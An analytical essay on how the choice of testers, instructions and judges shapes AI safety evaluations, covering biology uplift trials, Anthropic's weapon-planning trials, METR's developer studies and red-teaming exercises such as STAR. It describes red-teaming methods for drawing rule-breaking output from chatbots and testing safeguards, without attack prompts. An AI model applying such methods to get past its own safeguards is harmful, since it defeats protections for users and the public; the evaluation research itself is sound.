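| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Written and multiple-choice questions; coding and multi-step problems |
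| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | From 1.5 hours for many questions to 13 hours for the longest task |
| Models | Leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters | Largely the same generation of models from the same three companies |

The models are unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups of researchers offered many of the same ones, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The laboratory participants had the advantage, since the researchers had switched off the safety filters and added newer models during the trial.

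The definitions of a novice matter more. The laboratory trial excluded people based on their hands-on experience rather than their knowledge, so a biology undergraduate who had passed several courses could take part if she had spent little time on the three techniques. Many such participants would have met the entry requirement for OpenAI's student group, which was one university course in biology. Most of the ten people who answered the questions in the second paper probably would not have. Their degrees were in subjects such as English, film and communications, although one was studying computer science and another was specialising in neuroscience within a psychology degree.

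These ten were novices in biology but not necessarily in using AI. Most of the people who did the written tasks were in-person staff on hourly pay, and the paper reports that some of its participants had previously evaluated language models or worked on writing prompts for them. Someone with that background may get more out of a chatbot than a student with four hours of training, so people labelled "novices" may differ in their skill with AI.

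Because the same ten people worked both with and without AI, each person served as their own comparison, and a good guesser raised the scores in both conditions instead of just one. Their answers to hundreds of questions show fairly precisely how AI affected those ten people, but not how it would affect novices in general. Asking the same people more questions would not fix that.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. A language model can answer a written question directly, so the participant only has to copy the answer. In a laboratory, the participant still has to handle the cells without contaminating them and notice when they look unhealthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which fits with the idea that they needed to see the work done.

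Results within the second paper also vary sharply from task to task. On its longest problem, which took up to 13 hours, people without AI scored 58.2% and people with AI scored 53.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers think this is because everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, which left less for a language model to add. AI is less likely to show a benefit over a control group that already has a good source than over one searching the internet from scratch. The 47 people with technical backgrounds did this problem and the other coding tasks, while the ten did the questions, so the paper can't show whether the ten would have gained more or less from AI on the problems that the 47 attempted.

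Neither result therefore refutes the other, and averaging them into a single estimate of "novice uplift" would be wrong. The laboratory trial is closer to the physical work a novice would have to do, and the computer-based study is closer to the reading and planning beforehand. To find out how much of the difference is due to the testers, researchers would have to give the same people both kinds of work, or compare both kinds of tester on a single task.

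### Are novices interchangeable?

An evaluator could respond that the exact definition of a novice matters little. People who know nothing about a field can't differ in their specialist knowledge of it, whereas one expert may have spent a career on the problem in the test and another on something unrelated. On this view, evaluators need to choose experts carefully but can recruit almost any novices.

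The argument is partly right. A short test of specialist facts probably would not separate literature graduates from each other, and it would separate experts by what they had worked on. But the argument depends on the assumptions that specialist knowledge is what mainly determines performance and that people who qualify as novices really have none.

The second assumption fails in the laboratory trial. Before the work began, participants completed a 30-point questionnaire about their biology experience. Average scores were low, at 4.4 in the control group and 5.0 in the AI group, but the standard deviations were about as large as the averages, so experience varied widely relative to the average. Half of the control group scored 3 or less, while some participants scored above 10. On a task that takes weeks to learn, having used a pipette before might save a person several days.

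Reasoning ability may also have mattered, apart from subject knowledge. Participants took a test of nonverbal reasoning, which asks people to find patterns in shapes. In the control group, those who scored higher were significantly more likely to succeed at the cell task. The AI group showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so it could be a fluke, though it is plausible that people who reason well learn laboratory work faster. Two trials that apply the same two-week rule but recruit from different universities could end up with novices who perform quite differently.

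RAND's added teams differed even more. Neither the crimson teams nor the black team had much background in biology, so by that measure all of them were novices. With the same model in the same scenario, a crimson team produced the worst plan of all fifteen and the black team produced the highest-scoring one. Unless the gap was entirely luck, this shows that people without subject expertise can perform very differently, though three teams are too few to show much about the effect of team composition in general.

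When a test is too hard for novices, they can also look more alike on its main outcome than they are. Only nine of the 153 laboratory participants completed the core tasks. The other 144 all received the same result, whether they had nearly finished or hardly begun. When a task has only two possible results and a success rate of p, the variance of the results is p(1 − p). At a success rate of 6% this is about 0.06, less than a quarter of the 0.25 it reaches at 50%. Differences between participants could show up much more in the cell task, which more than half of the control group completed.

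Experts can also look interchangeable if nearly all of them pass an easy test. Whether novices or experts appear more varied depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the people, so the claim can't be true in general. An evaluator could check it for a particular task by giving the task to both groups without AI and comparing the spread of their scores. The comparison is more informative if the evaluator tracks progress step by step as well as recording success and failure, as the laboratory researchers did.

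The word "novice" covers people with different scientific backgrounds, so it helps to ask which novices a safety evaluation's result is supposed to describe. Somebody worried about an isolated person with no scientific education would learn more from testing literature graduates than biology undergraduates. The reverse would be true if the worry were a student who drops out of a biology degree.

### When experts set the standard

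Differences among experts also cause problems when evaluators use experts' performance as a baseline. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI outscored experts on three of four question sets. This is probably the paper's most striking finding, and it depends as much on the experts as on the novices.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. On the three tests for which the paper's text gives both groups' scores, the novices had up to 90 minutes, three to six times as long.

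| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Extra time alone did not bring novices up to the experts' level. Novices without AI had the same generous time limit and answered only about one virology question in twenty correctly. The experts, though, might have closed a gap of five or ten percentage points with another hour. The comparison shows that novices with AI and plenty of time did better on some tests than experts who had neither. That matters for safety, since a person planning an attack may have both. But the finding is narrower than "novices outperform experts", and it does not show that AI makes expertise worthless, because no expert in the comparison used AI.

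The experts also differed from one another, which their average does not show. According to the same paper, earlier research on the virology test found that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. The remaining 6% did at least as well as the model. If the evaluators had recruited only from that group, the same model would have fallen short of the expert baseline on the same questions.

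METR ran into a similar problem when it timed people on tasks. It measures an AI model's ability by its "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix a small set of problems in METR's own software.

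The contractors were competent programmers but were unfamiliar with this particular code. A maintainer builds up that familiarity over months, and qualifications or years in the profession would not reveal it. If a model could complete half of the problems that took contractors an hour, its time horizon on them would be one hour measured by contractors' times but only 3 to 12 minutes measured by maintainers' times. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to know whether a model could replace a newly hired contractor should use the first, and one that wants to know whether it would save its maintainers any time should use the second.

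## Skill in using AI and how it changes over time

Skill in using AI helps a person almost only when they have an AI model to use, whereas knowing a piece of software well helps a programmer with or without one. In potential-outcomes notation, skill in using AI raises a person's result with the AI, Y(1), and leaves their result without it, Y(0), nearly unchanged. It may also raise Y(0) slightly, since someone who writes precise requests to a chatbot probably also searches the web well.

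In the invented task from earlier, novices succeed 10% of the time without AI and 30% of the time with it. Suppose that half of them have used chatbots for months and succeed 40% of the time with AI, while the other half are new to chatbots and succeed 20% of the time. An evaluator who recruited only experienced users would measure an uplift of 30 percentage points, and one who recruited only beginners would measure 10, even though both control groups would succeed 10% of the time. Comparing the control groups of two studies usually reveals a difference in their participants' subject expertise, but it reveals little about a difference in their skill with AI.

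There is some direct evidence that the ability to work alone and the ability to work with AI are separate. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Weidmann that used item response theory, which estimates people's ability from the questions they get right while allowing for each question's difficulty. A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI fitted better than a model with a single ability, by about five standard errors. People who do well alone may still tend to do well with AI, but a score for one ability cannot replace a score for the other.

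Specialists can also fail to benefit from a capable model. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well alone. A trial of that size could have missed a modest benefit.

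### Where the skill comes in

If a tester's spreadsheet gives the wrong total, asking a chatbot "why is my total wrong?" produces a list of common causes, while pasting in the formula and saying which rows are missing will probably produce the actual cause. Similarly, many participants in the medical trial described earlier left relevant symptoms out of their first messages. Subject expertise also helps, because a person has to know which details matter to include them.

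The tester then has to judge the answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 83.1% of the novices with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. They were still badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for novices without AI, so access to the models improved self-assessment a little.

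Checking can even lower a tester's score. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly, *k* the share of those correct answers that the user keeps, and *r* the share of the model's wrong answers that the user puts right. The user's score is then

a × k + (1 − a) × r.

A user who mistakenly rejects one in ten of a model's correct answers loses 4 percentage points if the model is right 40% of the time, and can regain them by correcting about 7% of its wrong answers. If the model is right 80% of the time, the user loses 8 points and has to correct 40% of the wrong answers to regain them, and those are probably on the hardest questions. A level of suspicion that helped someone with a weak chatbot can therefore lower their score with a strong one. This fits the paper's finding that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, though that is only an association.

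Sometimes it is better not to use AI. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether AI was allowed for each task. The 16 developers expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, and afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

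The developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where METR allowed it. If they had always known when not to use it, being allowed to would not have slowed them down. So unless the result was a fluke, at least some of them used AI where it slowed them down. Their years of experience did not prevent this, and they did not notice it. Evaluators should be wary of treating testers' own estimates of how much AI helps them as a measure of their skill.

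### When the model does better alone

The novices in the computer-based biology study did much better with AI than without it, but often worse than the models did by themselves.

| Test | Models alone | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 49.2% (best model) | 25.3% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 60.5% (best model) | 42.2% |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.1% (average model) | 41.3% |
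| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) | 27.8% |

If the novices had seen the best model's answer to every molecular biology question and never corrected a wrong one, they would have had to discard about half of its correct answers to score 25.3%. They probably discarded fewer, because they had several models to choose from and could not know which would score highest. The researchers themselves could identify the best model only after marking the answers. Comparing novices with the best model therefore makes them look worse at using AI than comparing them with the average model would.

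Humanity's Last Exam is the clear exception. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured questions. But they stopped collecting data for this test early because a few participants found questions from it posted in full online, so some of the novices' lead may have come from the web.

Similar results are common outside biology. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) builds on a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that people working with AI do not on average outperform the better of the two working alone.

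An uplift trial therefore measures the model and the people using it together. If a model scores well alone but novices gain little from it, a safety evaluator has learned that these novices could not make full use of the model, and that more skilled users might. The model's solo score is then a useful warning, but people working with the model may exceed it. Riedl and Weidmann found that people working with AI improved even on questions that neither the person nor the AI could solve alone. A chatbot has no solo score for physical work, such as growing cells.

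### One model, two groups of testers

Anthropic tested one model with two groups of people, its own employees and outsiders supplied by a company called Sepal. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), a report on the model's testing, describes controlled trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control groups had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

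| Participants | Without Claude | With Claude | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 26 points | 2.08 |
| Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 30 points | 2.11 |

The trial leaves open whether skill with AI mattered. People who work for an AI company are presumably more practised with chatbots, and they scored 7 points higher than the outsiders with Claude. They also scored 3 points higher without it, so their uplift was only 4 points larger. Anthropic does not give group sizes or define the ± figures. If these are standard deviations and each group had ten people, a 95% interval for the difference in uplift runs from about 16 points in the outsiders' favour to 24 points in the employees' favour. Anthropic also tested several versions of the model, and the two groups may have used different ones.

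Scores varied more than twice as much with Claude as without it, and one employee reached 91%. This pattern would be expected if people differ in how well they use AI, but it disappeared in Anthropic's next trial.

For Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic used groups of 8 to 10 outside participants. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, people with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the interval for the ratio is about 1.7 to 3.7.

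If the people using Opus 4 had averaged 70%, the ratio would have reached the 2.8 threshold. They fell 7 points short, the same as the gap between the Anthropic employees and the Sepal participants when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A different group of eight or ten people could plausibly have put the model over the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, which was sensible given how few testers it depended on.

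The grading affected the results more than the choice of participants did. Under a rubric that Deloitte later updated, the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53 times instead of about 2.1 times.

### What practitioners say about uneven skill

Paskov and colleagues heard about these difficulties in interviews with 16 specialists who run such trials, out of 53 they approached. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 studies, nine of which were already published. Six of the studies were about biology, and seven were at least partly about whether AI could help an attacker cause severe harm.

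From the interviews, the researchers drew up nine challenges:

- choosing tasks and measures that reflect the real danger
- choosing what the control group may use
- recruiting people who resemble those of interest
- uneven and changing skill in using AI
- models that change during a study
- AI use that spreads to the control group
- participants' expectations of AI
- secrecy about methods
- interpreting results across models and over time

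Paskov and colleagues list uneven skill among the problems known in other fields whose usual remedies are inadequate for language models. One interviewee, the only one from an AI company, expected a person who had never used generative AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. Another said that comparing results over time is very difficult because the same people would be more familiar with language models six months later and so would perform differently. These are professional judgements, not measurements, but repeating the study can't easily fix the problem they describe. Researchers can rerun a benchmark's fixed set of questions on a new model in an afternoon, but repeating a human trial means recruiting people again, by which time people's skill with AI will have changed.

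Uneven skill can also distort a result by chance when a group has eight to ten people. If two or three heavy chatbot users happen to be assigned to the AI group, they could noticeably raise its average, whereas in the control group they would have little opportunity to use their skill.

In August 2025, METR began a second developer study with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, again randomising whether AI was allowed on each task. The returning developers' tasks took 18% less time when AI was allowed (interval from 38% less to 9% more), whereas AI had slowed the original group down in the first study. The new recruits' tasks took 4% less time with AI allowed (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

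By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the returning developers' result is a little over two standard errors from the original one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Practice could explain it, but the tools had improved over the same period, as they usually do outside a study. Many developers had started using coding agents, programs that carry out long stretches of work on their own. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and the ten developers who returned had chosen to do so. To isolate the effect of practice, METR would have had to give practised and unpractised developers the same tools at the same time.

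### The control group changes too

In explaining its biological trials, Anthropic argues that evaluators should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. That comparison was simple when a web search returned a list of links. Google now places AI-written summaries above many search results, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had to tell its control participants to use a search tab that omits these summaries. The way an "internet-only" control group searches is therefore increasingly different from how people search at home.

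Some participants may break the rule. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger worry than in a drug trial, where control patients probably can't get the drug. If a quarter of the control group secretly used a chatbot in the invented task, the group's success rate would rise from 10% to 15%. The evaluator would report an uplift of 15 points instead of 20, or a ratio of 2 instead of 3, making the model look safer than it is.

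Other people refuse to work without AI at all. When METR tried to repeat its 2025 study, one participant compared going back to the old way of working with crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks, and it believes that the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks. But the people it lost are probably among the keenest users of AI, and it considers the new data an unreliable guide to how much AI helps. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstated the problem by reporting that METR could not repeat the study.

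Once tasks had been assigned, some developers were also less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. As with the novices who quit the control group in the earlier example, losing the slowest of these tasks would make AI look less helpful than it is. METR is considering giving everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding tasks back. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but expects this would drive away more of the people who dislike working without AI.

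Evaluators also have to decide whether to update the baseline as AI tools improve. Suppose that people succeed at a task 10% of the time without AI, and that three successive models raise this to 20%, 30% and 40%. If evaluators compare each model with its predecessor, each release appears to add only 10 points, although the total gain is 30 points. An interviewee in the Paskov study called this a "boiling frog" problem. Anthropic guards against it by measuring success relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. However, this doesn't account for changes in the people themselves, who may have become slower or less patient without AI since then.

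A control group that uses the AI tools already on the market is more informative for a developer deciding whether its new model adds to the danger. A government asking how far AI as a whole has lowered the barrier to causing harm needs a control group without AI, even though such a group is becoming harder to recruit.

### Present skill and practised skill

One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that studies fail to distinguish between how well people can use AI for a task now and how well they would use it after a few years of practice. A trial measures present skill, but someone deciding whether to release a model usually also needs to know how well people could use it with practice, because the model may stay in use for years and its developer cannot take it back once people have downloaded it.

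In the invented task, a trial of beginners would correctly measure an uplift of 10 points on the day of release. If those beginners all became practised users, the uplift from the unchanged model would be 30 points, and a decision that relied on the trial would be wrong.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* gives a reason to think that many studies understate the skill people gain with practice. It re-analysed earlier experiments and found that people and AI tended to work together better when participants were told afterwards whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint performance when participants got this feedback and worse performance when they did not. Most of the experiments gave participants little opportunity to learn in this way. The paper calls the overall benefit of feedback tentative,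 and the analysis compares different studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

Real work often supplies such feedback. A programmer sees the program crash, and a novice in a laboratory sees the cells die, but someone writing a plan for Deloitte to grade learns nothing about its flaws until the trial is over. More time with the AI also helps. On most tests in the computer-based biology study, the scores of novices with AI rose as they worked, while the control group's scores hardly changed, so a one-hour session would have missed part of the gain.

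Practice could also come to matter less if newer models prompt beginners for the details they leave out. Beginners would then catch up with experienced users, and a trial of today's beginners would give a better estimate of long-run uplift. Evaluators can test this by giving the same version of a model to beginners and to people who have used similar models for months, each with their own control group, and reporting the two uplifts separately. Anthropic's trials with its own employees and outsiders had nearly this design, but they would have needed far more people and a measure of each person's skill beforehand.

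## Red teams: who attacks, what they are told and who judges the result

Evaluators who run a red-teaming exercise without a control group normally report an attack success rate instead of an uplift. This rate is the share of attempts that drew harmful or unwanted behaviour from the system. It depends heavily on the people involved, because red-teamers choose what to try and when to give up, and judges decide which attempts succeeded.

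A success rate also measures something narrower than an uplift study does. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using ordinary tools such as web search.

### One exercise from recruitment to result

In *STAR* (short for "SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming"), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) describe an unusually well-documented exercise they ran at Google DeepMind in January 2024. In 8,360 conversations, 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its content rules, and 286 people judged the results. About 200 people did both jobs, though never on the same conversation.

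All the participants lived in the United States, and all the attacks were in English. Because red-teamers tend to draw on their own experience when they choose an attack, the researchers recruited people of different genders and ethnic groups, but they could not find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted. Normally only members of a group judged conversations about it, so the exercise covered these groups less thoroughly. If the chatbot behaved worse towards them, the overall success rate for attacks would be too low.

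A program filled in a template to write separate instructions for each conversation. The instructions told the red-teamer which rule to try to make the chatbot break, how hard to push (low, medium or high) and what to pretend to be using the chatbot for, such as looking up information. For the rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, they also named a randomly chosen demographic group for the chatbot to target. The red-teamers chose the topic themselves. If gentle attempts succeeded 10% of the time and forceful ones 40%, the measured success rate for the same chatbot would be 25% with equal numbers of each and 40% with only forceful attempts.

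Weidinger and colleagues suggested 10 to 15 turns per conversation but let red-teamers decide when to stop. Conversations averaged 16.4 turns with a standard deviation of 11.3, so some red-teamers persisted much longer than others. Each conversation counted as one attempt whatever its length, so a patient team could achieve a higher success rate than an impatient one. Red-teamers were paid for their time, which gave them no financial reason to stop early, as a fixed fee per conversation would have.

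Two judges then read each conversation and rated whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely didn't". Judging took 1,622 hours, compared with 1,614 for the attacks.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Weidinger and colleagues had members of the targeted group carry out half of the attacks on that group and outsiders the other half, to see whether insiders were better attackers. Insiders succeeded 41% of the time if breaking any rule counted, compared with 35% for outsiders. If only the assigned rule counted, insiders succeeded 26% of the time and outsiders 29%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the exercise provides no good evidence that insiders attack better or worse than outsiders. But for the same conversations, the insiders' success rate was 15 percentage points lower when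 only the assigned rule counted.

### What "no harm found" means

Suppose a chatbot has one serious weakness. Each attempt by a strong team has a 2% chance of exposing it, and each attempt by a weak team has a 0.1% chance. If the attempts are independent, the strong team has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of missing the weakness in 100 attempts, and the weak team has about a 90% chance (0.999^100).

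Both teams could therefore report "no harm found in 100 attempts", but the evaluator should draw different conclusions. If she thought beforehand that the weakness was as likely to exist as not, and the team misses an existing weakness with probability *m*, the probability that it exists after a clean result is

m / (1 + m).

This is about 12% after the strong team's clean result and 48% after the weak team's, so the weak team's hundred attempts gave her almost no information.

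Real attempts are rarely independent, so finding no weaknesses is even weaker evidence of safety. A hundred variations on one idea may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. CSET (2025), summarising a workshop on AI testing, concludes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low. These warnings apply to strong teams too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red-teaming as effective in practice but notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

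Unlike the evaluator in the example, a real evaluator has to find out how good each team is. CSET suggests that tests of a model's safeguards could always include a version of the model without them. If a team gets no harmful content even from the unguarded version, its failure to get any from the guarded version is little evidence that the safeguards work. Success with the unguarded version shows only that the testers can obtain harmful content when nothing stops them. To measure how well teams get past safeguards, an evaluator could give several of them a version with a known weakness, without telling them about it, and count how many find it.

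### Who joins the team

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how much red teams differ. It examined public reports of six exercises, covering models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as well as a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON. Some teams were hand-picked experts, others were crowdworkers or convention visitors, and others were language models.

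The time spent on red-teaming varied widely, from about 30 to 50 minutes per task for crowdworkers and visitors to six or seven months in two of the reports. Some testers with little time kept attacking the same area because it easily produced harmful outputs. This can raise the success rate while leaving harder areas untested, so a high rate does not show that the team searched thoroughly.

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what organisations should disclose. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises, and only one of those had its full set of 38,961 attacks released. Reports usually gave crowdworkers' pay but not the cost of experts. The researchers therefore proposed questions for organisers, including how they chose the team, what expertise and incentives its members had, and what blind spots they might share. They also worried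 about conflicts of interest, because a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it often have no power to block it.

Many of the same problems remained two years later, at least among people who publish their work. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of red-teaming prompts. All 22 had backgrounds in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one said that judging some dangerous outputs requires a specialist. Eight used human judges at some stage, but most of the interviewees described no criteria for choosing them.

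These interviews reveal less about AI companies, because only three of the 16 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited from industry agreed to take part. Companies may choose their testers more carefully than the interviewees did, but outsiders cannot tell unless companies disclose how they choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists a team's composition and instructions among the influences on what red-teaming finds.

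A team can be good at finding one weakness and bad at finding another, so hiring the most accomplished experts would not solve the problem. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) expect experts to uncover deep-seated vulnerabilities, and members of the public to uncover failures that experts may not anticipate, such as those that appear only in certain languages or cultures. They recommend combining the two groups. In the earlier calculation, a team therefore has a different *m* for each weakness, and a reader cannot judge from a single label such as "expert team" how far to trust a clean result.

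### What the testers are told

Feffer and colleagues described a trade-off in how organisers instruct testers in 2024. Vague instructions avoid steering testers towards particular problems, but testers may then attack whatever is easiest and ignore the risks that matter in real use.

STAR provides some evidence of how instructions direct testers' attention. Weidinger and colleagues sampled just under 4,000 conversations each from their own exercise, an earlier Anthropic exercise and the DEF CON event, and grouped them by theme. About 42% of the STAR conversations fell into two groups about gender and racial bias, compared with 6% of Anthropic's and 3% of DEF CON's. A quarter of the DEF CON conversations were in groups dominated by passwords and personal or financial data, a theme that hardly appeared in STAR. An organisation that ran only the STAR exercise would have learned almost nothing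 about whether its chatbot leaked personal data.

Anthropic's and DEF CON's testers, who had more open-ended instructions, also concentrated their attacks on certain themes, though different ones. The three exercises used different people and models as well, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled comparison.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to isolate the effect of the instructions. They first reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones, and identified 13 ways in which instructions and their settings vary. Several concern the text, such as its length, how narrowly it names a risk, and whether it includes examples or defines harm. Others concern the testers and their working conditions, including expertise, incentives and time limits. Instructions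 ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some did not define harm.

The researchers then ran 22,500 simulated attempts. They took instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each one to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to autonomy, at three levels of specificity for each. This produced 45 sets of instructions. For each set, the same AI attacker made 100 attempts against each of five target models. Another model judged the responses, and 20,812 attempts produced usable results.

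The attackers in this experiment were AI models, so any effect on human testers is an inference. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| How specifically they named the harm | Broad 18.3%; intermediate 16.1%; specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%; medium 14.9%; long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%; without 14.4% |
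| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%; without 18.7% |

All four properties were statistically significant predictors of success, but the effect of specificity varied with the kind of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, attempts succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. The most specific instructions did best only for psychological harm, where 22.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 20.7% for broad instructions and 16.0% for intermediate ones. An organiser who read only the averages might therefore wrongly expect very specific instructions to work fairly well for every kind of harm.

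As with the teams of five discussed earlier, counting every attempt separately makes the evidence about examples and definitions look stronger than it is. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied how specific the instructions were, but they only recorded the instructions' length and whether they contained examples or definitions. The examples and definitions came with the original five texts and stayed in every rewrite. The published rates suggest that about two of the five texts included examples, so the comparison is between two texts and three, and those with examples may have worked better for some other reason. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences between texts, but five texts are too few to estimate those differences well.

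Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the target model affected the success of attacks. In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The comparison probably understates how much the target matters, because the five targets came from only two developers and a more varied set would probably have differed more. The main findings still held when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker, and when they used it as the target.

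Some of these effects are more likely than others to apply to people. A human tester can imitate a good example, much as a model does. The researchers suggest that definitions may have lowered success by triggering safety refusals, but human attackers do not refuse in that way, and a definition might even help them by making clear what they are looking for. People can also ask an organiser what an instruction means. Organisers could test which effects apply to people by randomly assigning red-teamers to different versions of the instructions in exercises they are already running.

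### When two judges disagree

Suppose two judges independently rate 100 outputs as harmful or harmless. They agree on 80 of them, and each judge calls 30 harmful. Both judges must therefore have called the same 20 outputs harmful and the same 60 harmless, and each must have called 10 harmful that the other called harmless.

| | Judge B: harmful | Judge B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: harmful | 20 | 10 | 30 |
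| Judge A: harmless | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds high, but two judges who never read the outputs would also agree fairly often. If each of them picked 30 outputs at random, both would say "harmful" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say "harmless" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges achieved:

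κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The disagreement affects the reported attack success rate. The rate is 20% if an output counts as harmful only when both judges say it is, 30% if the evaluator relies on either judge alone, and 40% if at least one judge has to say so. An organisation could therefore appear to halve the rate between two exercises by changing how it combines the judgements.

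Kappa also depends on how common harmful outputs are. Suppose each judge calls only five of the 100 outputs harmful, and they agree on 92 overall but on only one that is harmful. Chance agreement is then 90.5% and kappa falls to about 0.16, even though the judges agree more often than before. A low kappa can therefore mean that the model rarely fails and the judges disagree about the few hard cases. Comparing kappas from two exercises is misleading if their testers provoked harmful behaviour at very different rates.

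STAR had many judges and a four-point scale, so Weidinger and colleagues used a related measure called Krippendorff's alpha, which handles both. Alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when they reduced the ratings to "broken" or "not broken". An alpha of 0.50 means that judges disagreed half as much as would be expected by chance. The researchers call this level of agreement reasonable and comparable with earlier exercises, but a different pair of judges could easily have reached a different verdict on many conversations.

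Some disagreement is to be expected because red teams usually study risks whose definition or seriousness people may dispute. In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues classified 104 research papers by type of risk. Of these, 69 dealt only with risks open to such dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks that Feffer and colleagues considered undisputed, such as leaks of private information.

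### Error to remove or information to keep

Judges in STAR gave written reasons for their ratings, which helped to show why they disagreed. Some had interpreted the instructions differently. One judge might think that a short story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rule against promoting stereotypes, while another might think that depicting a stereotype was different from promoting it. Others disagreed about who was to blame when a red-teamer had pushed the chatbot into a harmful reply, and some held the red-teamer responsible.

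Disagreements like these are largely errors in the exercise. An organisation testing whether its chatbot breaks a rule needs everyone to apply the same rule, and the organisers could have decided beforehand whether fiction counts. Schwartz and colleagues argue that red-teaming needs rules for identifying violations as well as detailed instructions for the testers.

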